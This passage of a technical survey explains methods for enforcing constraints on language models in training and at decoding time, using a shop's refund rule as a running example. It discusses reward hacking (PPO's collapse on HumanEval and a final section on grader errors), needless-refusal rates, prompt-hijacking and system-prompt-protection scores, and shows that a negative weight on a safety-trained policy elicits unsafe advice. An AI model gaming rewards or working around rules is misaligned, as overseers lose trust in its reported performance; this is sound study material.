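*L3Ms* (2024) uses a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. In the shop's notation, a basic barrier adds $-\mu \log(d - \mathbb{E}[c])$ to the training loss. With a limit of 5%, the logarithmic factor is 3.5 at a violation rate of 2% and 6.9 at 4.9%, and it grows without bound as the rate approaches the limit. Training starts with a large $\mu$, which discourages the policy from approaching the limit, and then shrinks it in stages. Starting with a tiny $\mu$ makes training unstable because the penalty is negligible until the policy almost reaches the limit, then rises steeply. The logarithm is undefined once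 violations exceed the limit, so this basic version has to start from a policy that already complies.

### Meta's mixture of judges

A general assistant also needs different checks for different requests, so a single limit doesn't suit it. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a Meta system that sorts prompts into five groups: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement, and harmful requests. The first three share a reward model, while engagement and harmful requests each have their own. Training settings vary by group, and most groups have judges, which decide whether an answer satisfies a constraint.

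Some judges are programs that compare maths answers with the correct result, run unit tests on code, and check more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models that check for unsafe content, contradictions of verified facts, and refusals of harmless requests. An answer counts as a violation if it fails any judge assigned to its group.

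Unlike Safe RLHF, CGPO has no multiplier to tune. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of treating violations. The first, CRPG, gives a violating answer a reward of zero. It converts a compliant answer's preference score into the estimated probability that the answer beats a baseline answer to the same prompt. If B is the baseline, refund answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.82, 0.5 and 0.18, and their rewards after the gate are 0, 0.5 and 0.18. This removes both defects of the simple gate, since C now ranks above A and adding a constant to every preference score doesn't change the rewards. But if the shop also had a judge for blaming the customer, A and C would tie at zero again.

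CRPG can also learn something when every answer to a prompt fails. It subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, not of the group, so the failed answers fall below average and become less likely. It still doesn't rank the failed answers by how close they came to passing.

CODPO, the second method, builds a DPO pair from the compliant answer with the highest reward and the violation with the lowest. For A, B and C, the pair correctly ranks B above A. If the group also includes D, the curt answer that promises the refund and has a preference score of 2, D replaces A as the rejected answer. Nothing then directly discourages A, the violation with the highest reward. The third method, CRRAFT, discards violations and trains on the best remaining answer, here B.

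The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method and compared the results with DPO and PPO:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | HumanEval, no examples | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.3% | 79% | 59% | 2% | 17% |
| PPO | 24.8% | 81% | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |
| CRPG | 25.9% | 83% | 76% | 5% | 4% |
| CRRAFT | 43.2% | 83% | 70% | 2% | 12% |
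| CODPO | 18.1% | 70% | 57% | 1% | 24% |

PPO scored 0.6% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This looks like reward hacking rather than a loss of programming ability, because the same model solved 66% of the problems when the prompt included four worked examples.

The team also tested CRPG with all the judges removed and everything else kept the same. This isolates the effect of the judges, which the comparison with PPO doesn't do because PPO also used one reward model for every kind of prompt. Without the judges, CRPG's scores on coding without examples began to fall after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had, and its maths scores improved less.

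The safety results are less impressive. CGPO's formal objective requires every answer to satisfy every constraint, but the trained models still gave unsafe answers to 1–5% of adversarial prompts. CRPG had the fewest needless refusals and the most unsafe answers, and CODPO had the reverse. Safety and helpfulness still traded off against each other, even though no formula added them together.

### Essential criteria in a rubric

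Gates can also work inside a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that label each criterion essential or additional. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the answer and code compares it with the correct one. A grader scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1.

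The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion by scoring below 0.5, or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Repetition loops, mixed languages and excessive length also reduce it to zero.

Under the earlier refund rubric, A scored 0.35, B 0.85 and C 0.5. If declining the refund is the only essential criterion, A falls to 0 and the others keep their scores. The GRPO advantages become −1.29, 1.15 and 0.14, so training strongly discourages A's forbidden refund. It also slightly reinforces C's rude refusal, because C is now above the group's average. Making "does not blame the customer" essential as well would prevent that, but A and C would then tie at 0.

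Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate, which partly solves the problem of groups where every answer fails. Suppose three answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 on an essential criterion with a pass mark of 0.5. Rescaling gives 0, 0.33 and 0.5, so the best answer just passes the gate and the policy can learn from it. If all three had scored zero, they would have stayed at zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

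The same formula can heavily penalise good answers. If three answers score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on an essential criterion, the formula converts these scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An answer that scores 0.95 on two such criteria then counts as only partly meeting both, and its reward drops to zero because another answer did slightly better.

With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Training only on whether the final answer was correct gave 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model scored 73.5. The gain is consistent but small, and the comparison changes the rubrics, rescaling and gate together, so the gate may account for little of it. The team also reported whichever checkpoint had the best benchmark average, which probably inflates the scores for both methods.

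### Priority between every pair of answers

A gate acts only on answers that fail, so a secondary reward can still outweigh the main one among answers that pass. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GDPO, which standardises the rewards separately before adding them. Each task has a primary reward, such as correctness in maths, and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.5 on that reward. Secondary rewards, mostly for keeping answers short, can't exceed the primary reward on an answer that fails.

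Suppose one answer meets 90% of the shop's policy criteria and a warmer one meets 60%. Both pass, so both keep their full warmth scores. If they are the only answers in the group, they tie, as A and B did under GDPO.

The problem is worse when every answer has the maximum primary score. In an example from *CONCUR*, all eight answers to a maths problem are correct, but one has a slightly lower length score. Even if the difference is only 0.01, that answer's total is −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer can therefore be penalised more for a trivial difference in length than an incorrect answer is for being wrong.

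CONCUR adjusts the standardised secondary scores as little as possible to satisfy two conditions. An answer with a higher primary score can't have a lower secondary score, and answers with the maximum primary score must have equal secondary scores. It first averages the secondary scores of all answers at the maximum. It then sorts the group by primary score and replaces neighbouring secondary scores that are in the wrong order with their average. For example, if three answers have primary scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and secondary scores for warmth of −1, 1 and 0, the warmth scores become −1, 0.5 and 0.5.

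Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of maths, coding, instruction following and writing. The table compares GDPO with CONCUR-T, the default version:

| Model | Maths, GDPO | Maths, CONCUR-T | Writing, GDPO | Writing, CONCUR-T | All 15 tests, GDPO | All 15 tests, CONCUR-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
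| OLMo-3-7B | 50.2 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

Dropping the secondary rewards raised maths scores by more than seven points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than four. CONCUR kept most of the gain in maths and also improved writing. Separate tests of each condition showed that the rule about order accounted for the writing gain and the rule about equal scores for the maths gain. The grader that scored the writing benchmarks had also supplied the training reward. With a different grader, the writing gains were smaller, and CONCUR did worse on OLMo than five of the seven other methods.

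The default version would work badly for the shop. Suppose the refund limit is the primary reward and the preference score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the only secondary one. With the gate, GDPO gives A, B and C totals of −1.73, 1.73 and 0, which is the order the shop wants. CONCUR-T gives −1.73, 0.87 and 0.87, because B and C both have the maximum score on the limit and the method then removes the preference that separates them. In maths, this is useful because it stops the policy from shortening correct answers at the expense of accuracy. But the shop wants the best of the compliant answers, so it should use only the rule about order or add a separate score for blame that the gate doesn't control.

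### Are prohibitions special?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes that, in general, prohibitions are the requirements that deserve this kind of priority. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect each other. Errors, by contrast, are discrete, can be checked one at a time and stay errors in every context. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers and never readmits any, so with enough prohibitions almost any remaining answer should be acceptable. Preferences would then be needed only for qualities such as creativity and tone.

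The paper has no experiments of its own and relies mainly on results from methods that learn from negative feedback. In the best example, penalising wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones matched PPO on maths. But maths has a reliable test for errors, and the model had already learned a lot of maths. Other examples fit less well because KTO also learns from good answers, and Constitutional AI trained its reward model on comparisons, many of them human judgements of helpfulness.

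Sparrow's results also count against the idea that prohibitions are discrete and finite, since raters often disagreed about specific harm rules and some harms fell outside every rule. The study of Anthropic's 58 principles gives mixed evidence, because positive principles predicted preferences better but negative ones were easier to train into a model.

Cheng is right that prohibitions accumulate, but this is not enough to support Cheng's conclusion. An empty reply breaks none of the shop's prohibitions. The shop could also prohibit unhelpful replies, as Meta did with its judge for needless refusals, but applying that rule requires the same judgement about quality that Cheng wanted to leave to preferences. Prohibitions can also leave no acceptable answer. If the shop bans refunds after 30 days and also bans refusing refunds for goods that arrived broken, then either decision breaks a rule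 when a customer asks after 41 days for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken.

### When context changes the rule

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a system must first work out which constraints apply in the current situation. It should then discard the options that break them and choose the best of the rest. If no options remain, or if it is unclear which constraints apply, the system can ask a question, refuse or refer the case to a person.

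The claim has a short proof. Suppose two customers each ask for a refund on a kettle after 41 days, and only one of the kettles arrived broken. If the preference, rule and constraint scores don't record the fault, response A gets the same scores in both cases, and so does response B. Any fixed weights will then rank the two responses the same way both times, although the shop wants B for the working kettle and A for the broken one.

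The proof is sound, but it doesn't favour gates over weighted sums, because a gate that uses the same scores would make the same mistake. The fix for both is to include the missing fact, for example by changing the constraint to $\text{older} \wedge \neg\,\text{faulty} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{promises refund}$. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can work once it includes the relevant context.

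Their paper is also a position paper without experiments, though CGPO is a limited version of the idea, since it chooses judges according to the type of prompt. The main risk is that the system misreads the context. If it mistakes a refund request for an ordinary product question, the refund judge never runs. If it treats too many requests as risky, customers get needless refusals. Users can also misstate the context for their own benefit. If a fault qualifies customers for a refund, some will falsely say that their kettle arrived broken, so the assistant should ask for a photo or pass the case to staff before it promises anything.

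Cheng's approach works best where exceptions are rare and a violation is easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues are more convincing about ordinary business rules, which tend to have exceptions. For the refund limit, the shop should write the exceptions into the constraint before giving it absolute priority.

### Microsoft's draft ranking

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the same principle, the shop's assistant would report that it couldn't issue a refund rather than change the purchase date to get the request through.

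The ranking includes prohibitions, but it also requires a model to accept shutdown. It leaves questions that depend on context to judgement, such as when a creative solution becomes a way around the rules.

Turning the draft into a reward would raise the same problems as the refund limit. If a grader scored human control from 0 to 1, a strict ranking would let a difference of 0.01 outweigh any amount of useful work, even if that difference were only noise. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that CONCUR's rule about order has this drawback. A pass mark would avoid the problem, but Microsoft would then have to decide how much control is enough. When the draft was published, Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

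## Applying rules and constraints while the model answers

Training can make forbidden refunds rare, but it can't rule them out. To prevent them entirely, the shop has to control what the assistant writes as it writes, or check each answer before the customer sees it.

### Blocking tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could come next without breaking a formal constraint. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, a step known as masking, and rescales the rest:

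$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[y_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Developers mostly use masking to guarantee output that other software can read, such as JSON. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds only through a structured command, code can remove "refund" from the allowed actions whenever the purchase is older than 30 days. The assistant then can't refund the kettle, regardless of its training, but it can still promise a refund in prose.

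Masking also changes how likely the valid answers are relative to each other. Suppose the shop has managed to write a formal constraint against refund promises, and the assistant can open its reply with "Good news!" or "I'm sorry". Only 1% of the continuations of "Good news!" are valid, because the rest promise a refund, while all the continuations of "I'm sorry" are valid.

| Opening | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Correct share | Share with masking |
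|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: "Good news!" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% | 90% |
| Y: "I'm sorry" | 0.1 | 1 | 92% | 10% |

Without masking, 0.9% of answers start with X and are valid, and 10% start with Y and are valid, so X should open about 8% of valid answers (0.9 out of 10.9). With masking, X still opens 90% of answers, because neither opening breaks the constraint when the assistant writes it. After X, masking forces the assistant into a continuation that it would have chosen only 1% of the time, so customers would get many replies like "Good news! Your return period ended 11 days ago."

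*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for the size of the distortion. Masking divides the original probability of each valid answer by the product of the $Z_t$ values along its path. For X, that is 0.009 divided by 0.01, which brings it back to 0.9. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler example, a grammar that accepts five-digit binary strings but requires any string that starts with 0 to continue with zeros. A model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings should write 00000 once in 17 times, but with masking it does so half the time.

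The correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the answer will still end up valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this gives the right distribution:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{h(y_{<t}\,y_t)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

where $h$ is the probability of a valid finish from a given point. For X, this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8%. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, show that masking is exact only when every allowed token has the same chance of a valid finish. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to correct the distribution. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, it ranged from 17% to 68% for Qwen3-8B. On a grammar of balanced brackets it was 99.6%, though that is an extreme case, since the model almost never wrote valid bracket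 strings unprompted.

Computing $h$ exactly is #P-hard in general, as is the counting behind semantic loss. It is feasible when all the valid outputs can be listed, as with the shop's few refund commands, and Nie and colleagues removed the error completely on JSON formats with up to 2,000 outputs. A shortcut that takes less compute by looking only one token ahead was unreliable, reducing the error by 14% on brackets but increasing it on three JSON formats.

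### Whether masking makes answers worse

Developers have often blamed masking when a model reasons less well in JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of masking from that of the prompt by giving six open-weight models the same formatting request with and without masking. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths when masking forced it to write XML.

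Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. With the same prompt and format, masking matched or improved accuracy in their tests of models with up to 27 billion parameters. For example, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 60.7% to 66.1% on a task of joining the last letters of several names. The results probably differ because the two studies scored badly formatted answers differently. Lee and colleagues searched such answers for the result and gave credit if it was right. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it in the required format, which is bound to make masking look better.

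Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chain of reasoning, masking can't make a correct answer less likely as long as the constraint allows it. This is consistent with the example of the two openings because the proof compares masking with no constraint at all, which is easy to improve on when most unconstrained answers are invalid. In the example, masking raises valid answers starting with X from 0.9% to 90% of all answers, and leaves those starting with Y at 10%. But if the shop wants a reply that starts with "I'm sorry" (Y), correct conditioning would give it one 92% of the time, compared with 10% for masking.

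### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion because the assistant writes complete answers and discards any that break the constraint. In the example, 10.9% of answers pass, so the shop needs about nine attempts on average, and 8% of the answers it keeps start with X, as they should. However, the number of attempts has no upper limit, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes. In many structured tasks, fewer than 1% of answers pass, according to *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025). That paper's method records every opening found to have no valid continuation and removes its probability from later attempts. The acceptance rate can then only rise, and the distribution stays exact.

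Lipkin and LeBrun (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, apply rejection to single tokens. At each step, their sampler checks only the tokens it draws instead of the whole vocabulary, which takes orders of magnitude fewer checks. It also computes weights that correct for the distortion caused by enforcing constraints one token at a time. The more closely the model already follows the constraint, the fewer checks the sampler needs.

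Rejecting whole answers suits the shop mainly because a grader can read them, so the constraint doesn't have to be a grammar. A grader that catches 95% of forbidden promises would cut them from 100 a month in the earlier example to about 5, and roughly one answer in a hundred would have to be rewritten. If the policy broke the limit most of the time, the shop would need to cap the number of attempts and then pass the request to staff.

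### Ctrl-G

Ctrl-G, introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), uses a second, much simpler model to estimate the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. This second model is a hidden Markov model trained on text sampled from the language model. In a hidden Markov model, each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the one before it. Ctrl-G turns the user's constraint into an automaton, a small machine that reads the text token by token and ends in an accepting state if the constraint holds. To check that a text contains "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and the whole phrase found.

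Because both parts are simple, the system can calculate the chance of a valid finish by working backwards from the end of the text:

$$V_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} P(v \mid z')\; V_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s,v)\big)$$

Here $V_t(z,s)$ is the chance of finishing in an accepting state from hidden state $z$ and automaton state $s$, and $\delta(s,v)$ is the state the automaton moves to from $s$ after reading token $v$. At the end of the text, $V$ is 1 in accepting states and 0 otherwise. During generation, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the estimated chance of finishing in an accepting state if that token is chosen.

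The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. If it put the chances of a valid ending at 0.02 for X and 0.9 for Y, instead of 0.01 and 1, 17% of answers would start with X, which is twice the correct share but far below 90%. These errors affect how natural the answer sounds but not whether it is valid, because the automaton tracks the constraint exactly. When Zhang and colleagues required a sentence to end with "in the park", a masking tool produced a garbled sentence with the phrase stuck on the end, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

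Ctrl-G was also tested on story writing, where suggestions had to contain given phrases, have a given length, or both. Ctrl-G used a 7-billion-parameter model and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion parameters, and was compared with GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Ctrl-G met every constraint, while GPT-4 met 57% when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap in one. Human raters, who didn't know about the constraints, preferred GPT-4's continuations (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) but rated Ctrl-G higher for filling gaps (3.67 against 3.44). Both systems generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable, which would take a lot of computation in a live chat.

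An automaton can require the closing line "The returns team" or ban a list of phrases, but like any keyword search, it can't reliably detect promises. A larger automaton also takes more time per token, so a very long list of banned phrases would slow the assistant down.

### Blending several preference objectives

Developers can also adjust token probabilities to balance preferences. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with several policies, each trained for one reward with the usual KL penalty. The best policy for reward $r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, so multiplying the policies together, with weights that add up to 1, gives

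$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards, and the developer can change the weights without retraining anything.

Suppose the shop trains one policy on the preference scores, and it produces answers A, B and C 79%, 18% and 4% of the time. A second policy, trained with a reward of 3 for respecting the refund limit and 0 for breaking it, produces them 2%, 49% and 49% of the time. Blending the two equally gives 24%, 51% and 24%. B is now the most likely answer, but about a quarter of the answers still promise the forbidden refund. Putting 80% of the weight on the second policy lowers A to 7% but raises C, the rude answer, to 40%. No weighting of these policies rules A out, so blending has the same weakness as adding rewards.

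The equation applies to whole answers, but the method picks the single token with the highest blended score at each step. Like masking, this ignores how each token affects the rest of the answer, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce quality. With three objectives weighted equally, the method's reward was 12.8% higher than that from averaging the policies' parameters. On one pair of objectives, harmlessness and humour, it did worse than training a new policy on the weighted reward.

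The weights can have surprising effects. One experiment combined a coding model with two general ones. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the blend solved 45% of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. But with equal weights it solved only 22%, fewer than any of the three models on its own. A negative weight moves the blend away from what a policy learned. With a weight of −4 on a policy trained for safety, the system gave cheerful advice on burning down a house. Anyone who can set the weights can therefore use a safety-trained model to steer the system towards unsafe behaviour.

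### Reflect

Masking and Ctrl-G can't apply a written rule such as "do not blame the customer", because no automaton recognises blame. Rejection sampling can, if a grader reads the answers, but it discards faulty answers instead of repairing them. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) has the model review its own draft. The model first answers with all the principles in its prompt. It then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, and if any score is below 3, it writes a critique and a revised answer. Constitutional AI used a similar cycle to produce training data, whereas *Reflect* runs it on live requests and considers all the principles together.

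The tests used unusual principles that the models had not been trained to follow, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 judged the results and counted a score of 1 or 2 as a violation:

| Model | First set of principles: draft | First set: after Reflect | Second set: draft | Second set: after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
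| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The judge agreed with human raters about violations 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. On the first set of principles, Reflect used five times as many tokens as the draft alone. On a set that GPT-4.1-mini already followed well, it used 3.7 times as many, because fewer drafts needed revision. An alternative that always critiques the draft used up to 28 times as many on the first set and up to 58 times as many on the easier one. On the first set, the alternative's violation rate was 1.4%, less than half of Reflect's 3.5%, although Bell and colleagues describe the two methods' rates as comparable. Developers concerned about rare violations might accept the extra token use.

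Reflect depends on the model noticing its own mistakes. The model might give a draft that says "We did mention the deadline in your confirmation email" a 3 for avoiding blame and return it unchanged. Bell and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned a model on Reflect's revised answers. The model followed the principles much better without being reminded of them, and its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60. But running Reflect on this model could produce worse final answers than running it on an ordinary one. They suspect the fine-tuned model had learned to mention the principles by name, so its self-check passed answers that complied only superficially.

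### Choosing which instructions apply

Reflect assumes that the principles are compatible, but an assistant's prompt often contains conflicting instructions. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) describes Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Alignment (NSHA), which uses a solver to determine which instructions the model should follow.

A simple parser splits the prompt into separate instructions and gives each one an authority level: 0 for the developer's system prompt, 1 for the user, and 2 for tool outputs, documents and chat history. A language model then judges whether each pair of instructions is contradictory. Finally, a solver called Z3 chooses which instructions to keep. It sets $z_i$ to 1 if it keeps instruction $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and solves

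$$\max_z \sum_i B^{\,K-A_i}\, z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \neg z_i \lor \neg z_j \;\text{ for every contradictory pair}$$

where $A_i$ is the authority level, $K$ is the depth of the hierarchy and $B$ is a large constant. The system rewrites the prompt to contain only the selected instructions, with a note about those it rejected.

With $K = 2$ and $B = 10$, the late refund might look like this:

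| Instruction | Level | Weight | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: do not promise refunds after 30 days | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| User: refund my kettle | 1 | 10 | No |
| User: keep your reply short | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Tool: bought 41 days ago, under warranty | 2 | 1 | Yes |

If the model flags only the system rule and the refund request as contradictory, dropping the request gives a total of 111 and dropping the rule gives 21. The solver therefore drops the request and keeps everything else.

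In this prompt, any $B$ above 1 would give the same result, because the rule conflicts with only one request. If all three lower instructions contradicted the rule, it would prevail only if $B^2 > 2B + 1$, which requires $B$ above about 2.41. With $B = 2$, the rule's weight of 4 would be less than their total of 5. In general, strict priority holds if $B$ is larger than the number of lower-authority instructions. In a long conversation with $B = 10$, a customer's demand for a refund might appear as 11 separate instructions, which would outweigh the rule by 110 to 100. Yang and colleagues specify only that $B$ should be sufficiently large. A developer can set it based on the length of each prompt, or avoid the problem by solving for one authority level at a time.

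The solver's choice depends on an accurate list of contradictions. On 200 test pairs, half of them contradictory, the best detector was right 89.5% of the time. Four instructions make six pairs, so at that accuracy the whole list would be right about half the time if errors were independent. Most pairs in a real prompt are easier to judge than the test pairs, but a detector that looks at two instructions at a time could miss the conflict in the refund case. "Do not promise refunds after 30 days" and "refund my kettle" don't contradict each other until the tool note adds that the purchase was 41 days ago. The shop can avoid this problem by having code compare the dates and add "do not promise a refund on this order" to the system prompt.

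NSHA also doesn't address conflicts between rules at the same level, which Yang and colleagues consider rare. If the shop's ban on late refunds and its requirement to refund broken goods were both system rules, they would have equal weights, so the solver could drop either.

### The training loss in NSHA

Running a detector and a solver on every request is slow, so Yang and colleagues also trained models to make the same choices. They generated 43,380 examples, each with one answer that follows the instructions chosen by the solver and one that follows an overruled instruction. Their combined loss is

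$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_w - s_l}{\tau}\right) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the correct and incorrect answers. The paper presents $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ as a semantic loss that enforces the hierarchy. But dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_w}$ turns it into $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ is the same logistic preference loss as the main term with the temperature $\tau$ set to 1. It contains no formula and doesn't refer to the solver's variables. A true semantic loss would add up the probability of every outcome that satisfies a constraint. Here the solver's logic enters only through the choice of which answer counts as correct, and both terms receive that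 same label.

The extra term does change the size of the gradient. With the paper's settings ($\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$), it increases the gradient by only a tenth when the two answers are equally likely. Once the correct answer leads by 0.5, the main term's gradient is close to zero and the extra term's is more than five times as large. The extra term therefore keeps widening the gap when the correct answer is already ahead, as would any preference loss with a higher temperature.

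Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on IHEval, a benchmark of instruction conflicts. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Version | Single-turn conflicts | Single-turn, no conflict | Multi-turn conflicts | Language detection with conflicts | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5 | 88.4 | 26.6 | 4.5 | 59.9 |
| Solver while answering | 33.8 | 88.5 | 32.6 | 4.6 | 59.9 |
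| Combined loss | 35.5 | 87.8 | 26.7 | 6.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO on the solver's pairs | 47.6 | 88.3 | 36.6 | 70.7 | 58.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.6 | 82.5 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 56.7 |

The combined loss barely improved on the base model, while ordinary DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same data helped far more. This isn't a fair test of the loss, because DPO started from the fine-tuned model and the combined loss used a learning rate five times lower. Still, the results suggest that the useful part of the method is the data the solver helped label.

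The gains came with losses elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score for protecting its system prompt under conflict from 25.6 to 59.6, but lowered its score on the ordinary version of that test from 96.2 to 69.2. It also cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on single-turn tasks without conflicts from 79.6 to 27.0. DPO was less damaging, but it lowered Qwen's score for resisting prompt hijacking from 13.1 to 9.8. All three kinds of training also lowered Qwen's score for using a messaging tool when the extra instructions agreed with the task, from 83 to between 59 and 69.

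Using the solver while the model answers hardly affected results on single-turn conflicts, which shows another limit of the guarantee. The solver is guaranteed to choose the best set of instructions for the contradictions it receives, but a language model still writes the reply and may not follow them. The solver did help with conflicts in the messaging tool, raising Qwen's score from 1 to 77, though just prompting the model to reason step by step raised it to 80.

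### Preferences as soft constraints

NSHA enforces even the system rule only through a heavy weight. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) instead separates requirements from preferences. A MaxSAT solver receives hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and weighted soft constraints. It finds the solution whose broken soft constraints have the lowest total weight.

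For the kettle, the hard constraints might be that the shop gives no refund and must offer at least one of a refund, a repair or store credit. The customer wants a refund (weight 5), doesn't want to wait for a repair (weight 2) and doesn't much like store credit (weight 1). Offering a repair breaks soft constraints worth 7, and offering store credit breaks soft constraints worth 6, so the solver chooses store credit. Raising the weight on the refund to 1,000 wouldn't change this choice, because the hard constraints rule out a refund. The shop's rules take strict priority without the shop having to choose a large enough $B$.

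Orvalho and colleagues use a language model to translate the problem. It reads a description in ordinary language and writes Python code that builds the constraints and calls the solver. They tested this on 300 problems of three types: choosing the largest group of unconnected points in a network, scheduling jobs, and covering a list of items with as few or as cheap sets as possible. A solution counted only if it was valid and optimal under a reference encoding that the model never saw. In the solver version shown here, the model planned the encoding before writing the code:

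| Problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, solver | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected points | 0% | 56% | 0% | 51% |
| Scheduling | 0% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| Covering sets | 34% | 87% | 29% | 82% |

The solver made a large difference. It always returns an optimal solution to the problem it receives, so the remaining failures came from code that either didn't run properly or described a different problem. Preferences were especially hard to translate into code. With the solver, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92% of scheduling problems without preferences but only 20% with two of the three sets of preferences. Planning first helped the two strongest models but often hurt the weaker ones. For example, Qwen3-Coder's success rate on scheduling fell from 22% to 4%.

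Outside an experiment, there is no reference encoding to check the model's translation against. If the model turned "I'd rather not wait for a repair" into a hard constraint, or reversed the refund rule, the solver would return its answer with the same guarantee and no warning. The shop can limit the damage by writing and testing the hard constraints itself, so that the model translates only the customer's preferences. A mistranslation could then lead to a worse offer, but not to a forbidden refund. The assistant still words the offer, so the shop should check the final message for promises that the solver didn't approve.

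## Grader errors and reward hacking in combined rewards

Nearly every method so far relies on a grader or checker, and both make mistakes. During training, the model generates thousands of answers, and whenever a mistake raises an answer's reward, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but the behaviour it was meant to measure doesn't improve.

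### Whether several graders are harder to fool

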